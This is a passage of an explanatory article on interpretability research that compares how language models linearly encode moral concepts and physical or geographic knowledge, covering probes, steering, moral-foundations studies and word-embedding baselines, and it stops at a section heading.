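# Do language models encode moral knowledge the way they encode physical commonsense?

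## How researchers test what a language model encodes

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. A trained model can answer that a bowling ball is heavier than a balloon and that stealing is wrong. Because nobody enters facts into the model by hand, both answers must come from something the network acquired during training. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, disagree about whether physical and moral knowledge take the same form in the network.

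Some think a language model stores both moral and physical concepts as directions in an internal space. Sceptics think both are little more than records of which words occur together. Others single out morality, suspecting that what looks like moral knowledge is a general scale from approval to disapproval. The dispute matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, because many proposals depend on value learning, in which a system learns human values from data instead of from written rules. If a model's moral knowledge is more fragile than its knowledge of objects, or if the model doesn't act on that moral knowledge, then its competence about the physical world is a poor guide to how far people can trust its values.

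No study appears to have probed moral and physical concepts in the same models with matched sentences. Most comparisons use one team's moral results and another team's physical results, from different models and texts, so their conclusions depend a good deal on how each team took its measurements.

### Activations, probes and directions

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every piece of the text. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the layers as reading from and adding to a shared running total, the residual stream. Information in the residual stream can persist from layer to layer, and researchers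 can inspect it at any layer.

The standard tool is the linear probe, a classifier or regression that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the model's activations. A researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and fits one weight per entry so that the sum is high for sentences with the property and low for the rest. The model's own weights stay fixed. The fitted weights define a direction in activation space along which the concept varies if the probe is right.

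Subtracting the average activation of sentences that lack the property from the average of those that have it also gives a direction, and takes less computation than fitting a probe. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used this difference of means to study how models encode the truth of factual statements. It classified about as well as fitted probes, and changing activations along it had more effect on the model's output. Their explanation is that logistic regression, a common fitted classifier, adjusts its direction to reduce interference from other features in the data, so that direction may not match the concept's own.

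Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's output. While the model runs, the researcher replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets how much of it is added. If the output changes as predicted, the later layers respond to that direction.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two entries. The values below are invented, for two sentences about wrongdoing and two neutral ones.

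| Sentence | Group | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| He stole the bicycle. | moral | (5, 2) | 17 |
| He rode the bicycle. | neutral | (1, 1) | 4 |
| He betrayed his brother. | moral | (4, 6) | 18 |
| He phoned his brother. | neutral | (2, 5) | 11 |

The activations for the moral sentences average (4.5, 4) and those for the neutral ones average (1.5, 3). Subtracting the neutral average from the moral one gives the direction (3, 1), so a sentence's score is three times its first entry plus its second. The point halfway between the two averages, (3, 3.5), scores 12.5, which is the cut-off. A new sentence, "She forged the signature", has an activation of (4, 3) and scores 15, so it is classified as moral.

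The second entry in this toy model mostly tracks topic, since it is low for sentences about bicycles and high for sentences about brothers. It contributes little to the direction because each topic appears once in each group. If the researcher had compared only the betrayal with the bicycle ride, the direction would have been (3, 5), which mainly measures topic. Minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the feature under study, avoid this problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that on paired data the subtraction "cancels whatever the pair shares".

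Steering changes the same numbers. Adding (3, 1) to "He rode the bicycle" moves it from (1, 1) to (4, 2), which brings its score to 14, past the cut-off. This example doesn't show whether a real model would then continue the text as if someone had done wrong.

Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A "family" direction of (1, 3) would have a cosine of 0.6 with the moral direction, and one of (−1, 3) would have a cosine of 0. With thousands of dimensions, even unrelated directions lie almost at right angles, so a cosine near zero is weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately.

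### Three properties to compare

Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, state the assumption behind these tests, which is that models represent high-level concepts as directions in a representation space. The hypothesis has a strong form, which covers every concept, and a weak form, which covers some. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list several counterexamples to the strong form, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They argue that no result could refute the weak form, since a defender can always say that a concept that fails the test is not one that the hypothesis covers. They ask researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and texts for every claim, and whether the claim is about how the model forms a representation or whether later computation uses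 it.

A concept is *linear* at a given layer if a linear probe's error, on a stated range of texts, stays under a set tolerance. Whether a concept passes this test can depend on how the researcher describes it. Lee and colleagues recall an experiment on a small model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones were 62 to 75 per cent accurate, but probes trained to tell "my" pieces from "yours" reached 99 per cent. The model encoded each piece linearly by whose it was rather than by its colour. A failed probe for "wrong" could likewise mean that the model divides up the moral domain differently from the researcher.

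*Robustness* is how well a probe copes with distribution shift, a difference between the texts it is trained on and those it is tested on. Researchers measure it by the drop in accuracy from the training texts to the test texts. In the toy model, the sentence "His brothers, sisters and cousins came to dinner" might be at (2, 8). It would score 14, and the probe would wrongly classify it as moral, because no training sentence had a second entry above 6. Marks and Tegmark found a more extreme case in a real model, LLaMA-2-13B. True and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite one. A probe trained only on the first set would label true statements in the second as false, and false ones as true. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, both sets separated along the same direction.

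*Compositionality* means that the representation of a whole is determined by its parts and how they combine. The simplest version treats an activation as a sum of concept vectors, which is how *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the linear hypothesis. However, a sum does not depend on the order of its parts. "The guard struck the prisoner" and "The prisoner struck the guard" contain the same words, so their sums differ only if the vectors also encode who struck whom.

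For moral concepts, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, offers a numerical score. Take sentences in which two moral concerns collide, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, where care conflicts with authority. Fit a probe that separates such dilemmas from neutral sentences, then compute how much of its direction lies in the plane spanned by the separate "care" and "authority" directions:

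S = ‖projection of the dilemma direction onto that plane‖²

When directions are scaled to length one, S is 1 if the dilemma direction lies entirely in the plane and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. For example, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) scores 0.36 against the plane of the first two axes. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.001, but a dilemma direction can easily score higher than that if all moral sentences have something in common. A more informative comparison is the dilemma direction's score against the plane of two concerns that do not belong to the dilemma.

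### What the probes look for

"Moral knowledge" and "physical commonsense" each cover several targets, and a study usually tests one or two.

| Target | An example of what a probe must tell apart or recover |
|---|---|
| Moral relevance | He stole the bicycle / He rode the bicycle |
| Type of moral concern | He hit his brother / He betrayed his brother |
| Moral verdict | He returned the lost wallet / He kept the lost wallet |
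| Object property | the weight of a bowling ball / the weight of a balloon |
| Spatial position | whether the cup in a story is left or right of the plate |
| Geography | the latitude and longitude of Rome |
| Possibility of events | The boy lifted the balloon / The boy lifted the cathedral |

Most researchers take their categories of moral concern from Moral Foundations Theory, which psychologists including Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed to explain how morality varies across cultures. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, summarise its five foundations, each with a positive and a negative pole: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation. Later versions add liberty and oppression. The theory also predicts that the foundations fall into two sets, which researchers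 can look for in a model's geometry. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into groups. Reblitz-Richardson, who calls the choice of this theory pragmatic, mentions a rival that derives seven moral domains from the theory of cooperation.

Researchers often take moral verdicts from the ETHICS benchmark, which Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Its more than 130,000 scenarios cover justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality, and a model has to predict judgments that most people share. In the commonsense part, a narrator describes an action, and the label marks whether it was clearly wrong. In the well-being part, the model instead ranks situations by how pleasant they are for the person in them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the benchmark requires a model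 to connect physical and social knowledge to value judgments. A low score can therefore result from gaps in physical or social knowledge as well as moral knowledge. For example, a model that did not encode bleach as poisonous would misjudge someone who served it.

Both moral sentences in the worked example above describe wrongs, so the direction (3, 1) might mark relevance ("concerns morality") or verdict ("deserves blame"). Scoring "He returned the lost wallet" would help to separate the two readings, because a high score would favour relevance and a low score would favour blame. If the moral sentences described equal numbers of good and bad deeds, the verdict would tend to cancel in the average, and the resulting probe could detect moral subject matter very well while carrying no information about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson calls detecting moral subject matter "a low bar".

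Verdict probes have the opposite weakness, because they can mistake pleasantness for moral goodness. Xie and colleagues observe that the word "dessert" evokes pleasure without being morally relevant, so a probe that separates good deeds from bad ones by pleasantness would rate dessert as morally good. According to *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (2021), a topic can also gain moral relevance through its link with authority while attracting no positive or negative feeling. A 2013 Pew survey that Xie and colleagues used separated moral relevance from moral judgment by letting respondents in 40 countries call a practice acceptable, unacceptable or "not a moral issue".

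Each of Reblitz-Richardson's six probes separates sentences about one moral foundation from matched neutral sentences, so a "care" probe could succeed by detecting moral relevance in general. To test whether the model distinguishes between types of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, researchers must compare the six probes' directions with one another.

The physical targets differ just as much. A bowling ball's weight is a stable fact that a model can learn from thousands of texts. A cup's position in a story holds only within that story, so the model has to infer it from the surrounding sentences. Rome's location is also stable, but the names of nearby places tend to appear together in text. Judging whether an event is possible requires combining facts, and a model might encode a cathedral's weight and a boy's strength without combining them.

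Probes for whether an event is possible also face a confound, because sentences describing impossible events tend to be improbable. Marks and Tegmark had the same problem with truth. They addressed it partly by including negated statements about cities. The truth of these statements was negatively correlated (−0.63) with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned them, so a probe that tracked only probability would fail.

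The same issues affect comparisons between moral knowledge and physical commonsense. For example, latitude is a number from an atlas, while a moral verdict is a yes-or-no label that rests on human agreement. It would be fairer to compare harm with weight, both measured on graded scales.

### Why a high score is not enough

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the model. For example, a probe with enough weights may memorise its training examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. If a probe gets 90 per cent on real labels and 85 per cent on random ones, its high score is very weak evidence about what the model encodes. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021)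 adapts the check to geography by reporting the percentage by which the probe's error is lower on true data than on shuffled data. Another common baseline is a probe on static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context.

Passing these checks supports the claim that the activations contain the information, but leaves open whether the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, attributes this limitation to the method's design. Researchers train the probe after training the model, and they score the probe without reference to the model's own predictions. He cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could recover a property that was useless for the task the model had learned.

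In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes for year of birth to Llama-2-7B's activations on 8,000 prompts about named people born in the twentieth century. Ordinary least squares, the plainest regression, fitted those prompts with an error of 0.067, on a scale where always guessing the average would give 1. They then took a person born in, say, the 1920s, replaced the part of the activation along the probe's direction with the corresponding part from someone born in the 1980s, and checked whether the predicted decade moved. With the least-squares probe it hardly moved, and the error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no swap. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, decoded the year less well (0.25) but cut the swap error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction they had optimised for the swap itself.

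The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal axis of the activations, the weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the axis's covariance with the birth year, σ² is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty. Ordinary least squares sets λ to zero. An axis along which activations barely vary then gets an enormous weight from a trace of accidental covariance, and such axes come to dominate the probe although the model ignores them. In this experiment the best decoder was the worst guide to what the model uses.

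To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers therefore have to intervene, by steering, by a swap like the one above, or by removal. In removal, or "amnesic probing", the researcher subtracts an activation's component along the probe's direction and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. In the toy model, this moves "He stole the bicycle" from (5, 2) to (−0.1, 0.3), where its score is exactly 0. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may behave as before after removal because it holds the same information elsewhere, and that low probe accuracy does not prove that a concept is absent, since the probe may be too simple to find it.

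Claims that a model has a "world model" ask for more still. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define one as a simplified state of some part of the world that a simple function, such as a linear probe, can recover from the network's activations. A floor plan inside the controller of a robot vacuum cleaner would qualify. Accurate behaviour alone would not, since a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table. To exclude trivial cases they add conditions:

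- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function recovers the same state directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the output, so that the task did not force it.
- It is *causal* if it predicts some varying aspect of the output, which researchers check by altering the encoded state and watching the output follow.

The term is most useful when it requires all three conditions, but a high probe score establishes none of them. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography, so Li and colleagues decline to conclude that a model has learned a world model when latitude and longitude can be read from its activations. A probe for moral verdicts can fail the second condition if the researcher reads the activation just as the model is about to answer "yes, that is wrong", because the probe may have detected only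 the upcoming answer.

The definition does not restrict the "world" to physical objects. One of Li and colleagues' examples is a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing that neuron at one value made the network produce positive text, and fixing it at another made the text negative. By the same standard, a language model could have a world model of what people condemn, whether or not there are moral facts beyond people's judgments. For general-purpose systems, Li and colleagues expect at most local world models, which hold for some kinds of input but not others.

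## The view that moral and physical knowledge are encoded alike

A language model learns moral and physical knowledge from the same text, by the same procedure, and developers reserve no part of the network for either. The simplest expectation is that the model encodes both as directions in activation space, with physical directions corresponding to facts about the world and moral directions to human judgments. No single researcher seems to advocate this view. The evidence for it comes from researchers who studied one domain or the other, and it is considerably stronger for one domain than for the other.

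### One learning process for both

How often two things appear together in text seems to have a lot to do with whether a model encodes the link between them linearly. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, started from a puzzle in earlier work. A single linear map could take a model's activations from a country to its largest city in more than 80 per cent of cases, but from a star to its constellation in fewer than 30 per cent. For about two dozen factual relations, they fitted a map

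o ≈ Ws + b

to eight examples, where s is the activation for the subject ("France") and o is the activation from which the model produces its answer ("Paris"). They then used the map to edit a subject's activation and checked whether the model switched to the answer they intended. Success correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and answer had appeared together in the training text. In OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, relations became almost perfectly linear once their pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average. In GPT-J, another open model, the figure was about 2,000. It made no difference how early in training a relation passed the threshold.

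There must be far more than 2,000 passages that connect theft with guilt, punishment or shame, so if the same rule covers moral content, common moral judgments should be linear too, though this is still a guess. Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations because they are much easier to count. One can count how often "France" appears with "Paris", but there is no single word to look for alongside "stealing".

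Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where a direction for latitude or for the year could come from in the first place. They assume that the rate at which two words appear together depends on how common each word is and on the distance between the things they name:

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance between i and j)

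Two months that are three months apart, for example, should co-occur about equally often wherever they fall in the year, and counts from real text support this. From this assumption, Karkada and colleagues prove that if a model learns only from co-occurrence, the words' positions along each main axis of its space rise and fall in a wave with a coordinate such as the date. The waves are slow on the first axes and faster on later ones. The slowest wave alone puts historical years in rough order, and a linear probe that also uses the faster waves recovers the date more exactly. Months form a circle because the calendar repeats. The circle remained even when the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, since many other words also vary with the season.

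A defender of the view can extend this argument to morality. If people's disapproval of an act changed the frequency of hundreds of words around it, such as "ashamed", "victim" and "apologised", disapproval would be a hidden coordinate like the season, and a model should encode it in much the same way. This is an extrapolation, because Karkada and colleagues tested only months, years and places. Sceptics can also cite their result, because the same shapes appear in static word embeddings.

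### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2. They ran names through the model one at a time and saved the activation at the last piece of each name. On part of each list they fitted a ridge probe, which chooses its weights W to minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A holds the activations, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and λ is the ridge penalty. They scored the probe on the remaining names by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

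| Names | Number | Probe predicts | R², 7B model | R², 13B | R², 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
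| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Gurnee and Tegmark call the encoding linear because nonlinear probes scored barely higher than linear ones on world places (0.926 for the largest model) and sometimes lower on other datasets. Adding a question about the place's location made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. Scores were also low for New York, which they suggest is because most of its entries are obscure places, such as the Borden Avenue Bridge, that few texts mention. This fits the frequency threshold of Merullo and colleagues.

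Gurnee and Tegmark also raised the objection to their own result that a model might encode only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn each country's latitude from the training labels and put every French town at the centre of France. It would score well, but the map would be in the probe and not in the model. To check, they left one country at a time out of the training data and tested the probe on it. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong spot. For New York boroughs, the error rose to 0.433, close to chance.

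They took the world result as weak evidence that the model itself encodes position. They also found single neurons whose activity tracked location or date, and setting one such neuron in the 7B model to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They concluded only that these models have "basic ingredients of a world model", and a later reanalysis has raised the question of how much of the result comes from word associations.

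### Positions and possible events

Spatial relations between everyday objects are closer to physical commonsense than Rome's latitude is. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested these relations with sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and nonlinear probes did no better. However, every sentence stated the relation outright, so the probes may have succeeded by detecting only a trace of a word the model had just processed.

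Judging what can happen is harder, because the sentence doesn't contain the answer. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, worked with four categories, which they illustrate with ways to chill a drink:

- *probable*: using ice
- *improbable*: using snow
- *impossible*, because it breaks a law of nature: using fire
- *inconceivable*, because the words don't fit together: using yesterday

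For each pair of categories, they took minimal pairs of sentences, such as one about baking a cake inside a freezer and one about baking it inside a sigh. They averaged the differences in activation at the final full stop to get a direction. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which one scored higher along that direction.

The tests came from three other datasets, so they were more demanding than a test on held-out sentences of the same kind. The impossible events in the training examples broke physical laws, but one test dataset included biological impossibilities, such as someone about to be born with two wings. Another reversed the roles in a sentence, so that "The teacher bought the laptop" became "The laptop bought the teacher". The third was designed to mislead a model that relies on association. For example, a microscope is more closely related to scientific research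 than a traveller is, but only the traveller could fund the research.

In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions classified every pair of categories at least as well as the probability the model assigned to the sentences. On the microscope sentences, probability was systematically wrong while the directions remained reliable. These results partly remove the confound between impossible and improbable text, at least for larger models. In smaller models the results were mixed, and probability was better at separating probable sentences from inconceivable ones.

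Lepori and colleagues then asked whether the directions matched human judgment as well as the experts' labels. They scored each sentence along three directions and fitted a simple regression to predict what share of participants would put it in each category, leaving out the sentence to be predicted. Some results from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, show the percentage of participants who called an event possible, next to the two predictions:

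| Someone is about to ... | Participants (%) | Predicted from directions (%) | Predicted from sentence probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100 | 99 | 70 |
| clean a cloud | 5 | 9 | 57 |
| go without sleep for five hours | 100 | 94 | 59 |
| go without sleep for five days | 53 | 67 | 63 |
| go without sleep for five years | 5 | 25 | 60 |

The directions reflected people's doubts about the borderline case, while predictions from sentence probability hardly changed. Across a larger set of sentences, the direction from probable to improbable also correlated well with people's ratings of how likely an event was. The direction from improbable to impossible was harder to interpret, since it correlated with likelihood, ease of imagining, grammaticality and whether the sentence made sense. Inconceivable events separated from the rest first, and improbable events from impossible ones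 last, as models got larger, as training went on, and from earlier to later layers. Young children also have trouble distinguishing improbable events from impossible ones.

Steering gave some preliminary support for the idea that models use these directions. When Lepori and colleagues added the direction for impossible events, Gemma-2-2B completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "new song" and "snake" instead of "spoon". They compared this only with no steering, not with adding a random direction of the same size, so part of the strangeness may come from disturbing the model.

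This is probably the most useful physical result for a comparison with morality. As with moral verdicts, the target is graded, people disagree about the middle of the scale, and the model has to combine several words to get the answer.

### A moral direction in BERT

The moral part of the argument began with *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, by Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021). They used a version of BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, that had been adapted to produce one vector per sentence. They turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions ("Should I lie?"), averaged each verb's vectors over several phrasings, and computed the axis along which the verbs differed most. This axis, the first principal component, explained 25.64 per cent of the variance. They named it the moral direction and scaled it so that "kill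 people" scored −1.

To test it, they asked 29 students and 234 online participants to answer yes or no to questions of the same kind. The scores correlated with the share of yes answers at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group. The scores depended on context as well as the verb, since "killing people" scored −1.0 but "killing time" scored 0.4. The direction also picked the more acceptable of two statements in 84.16 per cent of 966 pairs from the ETHICS benchmark, without training on them. In one pair, the narrator shoots at a paper target in one statement and at a person in the other.

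A correlation of 0.79 corresponds to about 62 per cent of the variance, well below the 88 to 91 per cent for world places. But the comparison favours geography, because Gurnee and Tegmark fitted thousands of weights to the true coordinates of a large set of places, whereas Schramowski and colleagues never fitted their direction to anyone's moral ratings.

Their method still depended on human guidance. They chose verbs that earlier work had ranked as very positive, very negative or in between, and when they drew verbs at random instead, the correlation with human answers was moderate at best. So morality becomes the main way actions differ in BERT when the researcher picks actions that differ morally, not for actions in general. Some scores were also far from the human answers. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, although the students were evenly split and most online participants approved. An axis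 that tracked how dangerous or unpleasant the words sound might make this error. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1, against 0.8 and 0.9 from the two groups.

Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025) report in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* that linear probes can distinguish the moral foundations in newer models, most clearly in the middle layers. Activations from those layers also predicted how wrong people judged an act to be, and their structure resembled patterns of activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region near the back of the brain. This adds a second kind of match with humans to the evidence, but arranging stimuli similarly does not show that the model and the brain process them in the same way.

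### Moral foundations in 14 models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of how models encode moral knowledge. It covers seven base models, trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version of each, which developers trained further to follow instructions. The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have 7 to 70 billion parameters.

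Yu and colleagues took a standard set of one-sentence scenarios about the five original moral foundations and used GPT-5-mini to expand it to about 200 scenarios per foundation, which human experts checked. As a control, they prepared the same number of scenarios about social norms, which concern convention rather than morality. Each foundation's direction is the difference between the mean for its scenarios and the mean for the control. On an automatic sentiment score, the moral scenarios were not generally more negative than the control. Those about loyalty were more positive and those about authority more negative, so shared unpleasantness is unlikely to explain all five directions.

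They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled with a single foundation and high confidence. No post had played any part in building the directions. In all 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation, the posts about the foundation scored higher on average than the baseline posts. This matters for the view, because it suggests that moral directions come from predicting text, as the maps in Llama-2 do, and do not depend on later training in how to behave. (Further training strengthened the directions in some families and weakened them in others.)

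The separation Yu and colleagues report between moral foundations and baseline posts is much weaker than their phrase "highly separable linear axes" suggests. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline post. Guessing would give 0.5, and the weakest of the 35 cases was just above 0.55. The median was 0.562 for loyalty and 0.611 for authority, the highest of the five foundations. The strongest base model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.661. Their main measure, the distance between the two groups of scores divided by the spread within them, ran from 0.16 to 0.71. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the curves would overlap by about 94 per cent at the low end and 72 per cent at the high end. These directions carry some information about moral content, but not enough to sort individual posts.

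The way Yu and colleagues chose layers also makes their uniformly positive result less surprising. For each case, they discarded the layers where the order was reversed and reported the layer with the largest separation, using the same posts to choose the layer and to measure the result. Reversals were common in some models. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the direction pointed the wrong way in 33 per cent of layers on average. Choosing the layer on one half of the posts and reporting the score on the other would give a fairer estimate.

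The test was hard, though, because the directions came from tidy, mostly machine-written sentences of about 13 words and had to work on Reddit posts. Gurnee and Tegmark's main test used names from the same lists as the training names. This difference must explain some of the gap between an R² of 0.9 and an AUC of 0.6, but nobody can say how much without a common test.

The five directions only partly reproduced the theory's split between foundations that protect individuals and those that bind groups. Loyalty and authority, which both bind groups, were so close together in all 14 models that they were barely distinct. But fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was separate from the other four foundations in 12. Yu and colleagues point out that the groupings also vary across human cultures, so models that depart from the theory may still group the foundations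 as some people do.

They also used sparse autoencoders to look for finer units. These networks re-express an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one vector close to the care direction responded to descriptions of physical suffering and another to emotional distress. These two vectors are rough moral counterparts to Gurnee and Tegmark's neurons for place and time.

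### What the view predicts

In both domains, researchers find linear directions that predict something outside the model, so the evidence is similar in kind. Scores are higher for physical knowledge, but the methods differ so much that a defender of the view can attribute the gap to measurement. However, if frequency, noisy labels or a harder test can explain away any moral shortfall, the view is compatible with any result. Its defenders need predictions that hold once those factors are equal.

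This view predicts that moral concepts have several distinct directions in a model's representations, as latitude and date do, and that concepts are ordered by degree along each one. Murder should lie further along a moral direction than shoplifting, just as an anvil lies further along the weight direction than a kettle. Moral directions will probably be somewhat similar to one another, but no more so than physical directions are. If nearly all the moral directions lay along a single axis, that would suggest the model uses a general scale of approval instead.

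When the texts change, moral and physical probes should lose about the same amount of accuracy if their topics are equally common in the training data and the change is equally large. Both kinds of probe should lose more accuracy on rare topics. A probe for moral verdicts on an unusual custom should fail about as badly as a probe for the coordinates of a minor New York bridge, and a probe for verdicts on theft should stay as reliable as one for the position of Paris.

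A sharper test is to compare sentences that arrange the same words differently. The directions for possible events distinguish a teacher who buys a laptop from a laptop that buys a teacher. Moral directions should likewise separate "The thief robbed the widow to feed the child" from "The thief robbed the child to feed the widow" wherever people judge the two differently. The contrast between killing time and killing people is a weaker test because the one word that changes could account for the whole difference.

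Finally, if the view is right, models should use both kinds of direction, and changing a moral direction should change moral answers as specifically as changing a date direction changes dates. Yu and colleagues report that steering along their directions shifts a model's answers to moral questionnaires. But Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found that the components that drive moral answers matter about as much for judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence. This overlap challenges the prediction, but they did not test physical facts, so physical judgments, such as those of weight and size, may overlap just as much.

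## The view that both are word associations

A sceptic can accept almost every result in the previous section and still doubt that a language model has a map of the world or a sense of what people condemn. Texts about neighbouring places share words for languages, food and weather, and texts about wrongdoing share words such as "victim" and "ashamed". A model trained to predict words will tend to give similar activations to names and sentences that appear in similar contexts, and a probe could recover latitude or moral content from those similarities alone. On this view, moral and physical knowledge take the same form only because both are records of which words occur together.

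### One fixed vector per word

Static word embeddings are one way to test this view. They are based on the idea that a word's neighbours reveal a good deal about its meaning. O'Connor (2025) illustrates this idea with an unfamiliar food in *Word Embeddings (more)*, a set of university lecture slides. Someone who reads that ong choi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, and who has read similar things about spinach and chard, can guess that it is a leafy vegetable.

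Word2Vec, a widely used embedding program, does this for a whole vocabulary. It gives each word *w* a vector and each possible neighbour *c* another, and adjusts both until

P(*w* and *c* are real neighbours) = σ(*w* · *c*)

is high for pairs that occur near each other in the text and low for pairs drawn at random. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors, typically 300 numbers long, and after that the vectors never change. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit".

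Researchers usually represent a name or a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words, which discards their order. A probe trained on these averages uses nothing that comes from processing the sentence, so a language model's score is evidence of more than word associations only if it is higher than the probe's score on the averages. That baseline is also a lower bound on what word associations can support, because a single vector per word captures them only crudely.

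### Places and dates without a language model

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static word vectors in place of Llama-2's activations, keeping the same names, train-test split and type of probe. The comparison covered two of the six datasets, places worldwide and historical figures. Averaged word vectors from three standard embeddings reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the places' coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for the figures' year of death. Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 and 0.78 when Barenholtz ran it on the same data.

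Part of this gap may come from ambiguous names. Averaging the vectors for "George" and "Washington" mixes the president with the city, the state and other people named George. Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, an embedding that gives each Wikipedia article a vector based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. These entity vectors are also static, but each represents a single place or person. They exist for 89 per cent of the places and 63 per cent of the figures. The table covers only those names, which are somewhat easier for every method.

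| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
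| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For year of death, the difference between entity vectors and Llama-2-7B is too small to distinguish from chance. For places, the entity vectors match Pythia on R², but their median error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so placing a few names on the wrong continent can lower it sharply even when most predictions are accurate. Since Pythia is usually much closer to the right spot but has the same R², its worst errors must be bigger.

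Barenholtz also looked for the words that carry the geographical signal. Names of places further east were more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names further west to American universities such as Purdue and UCLA. Names further south were more similar to "Mozambican" and "dengue". Similarity to some of these words correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of them is a coordinate.

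### Sorting by country and by century

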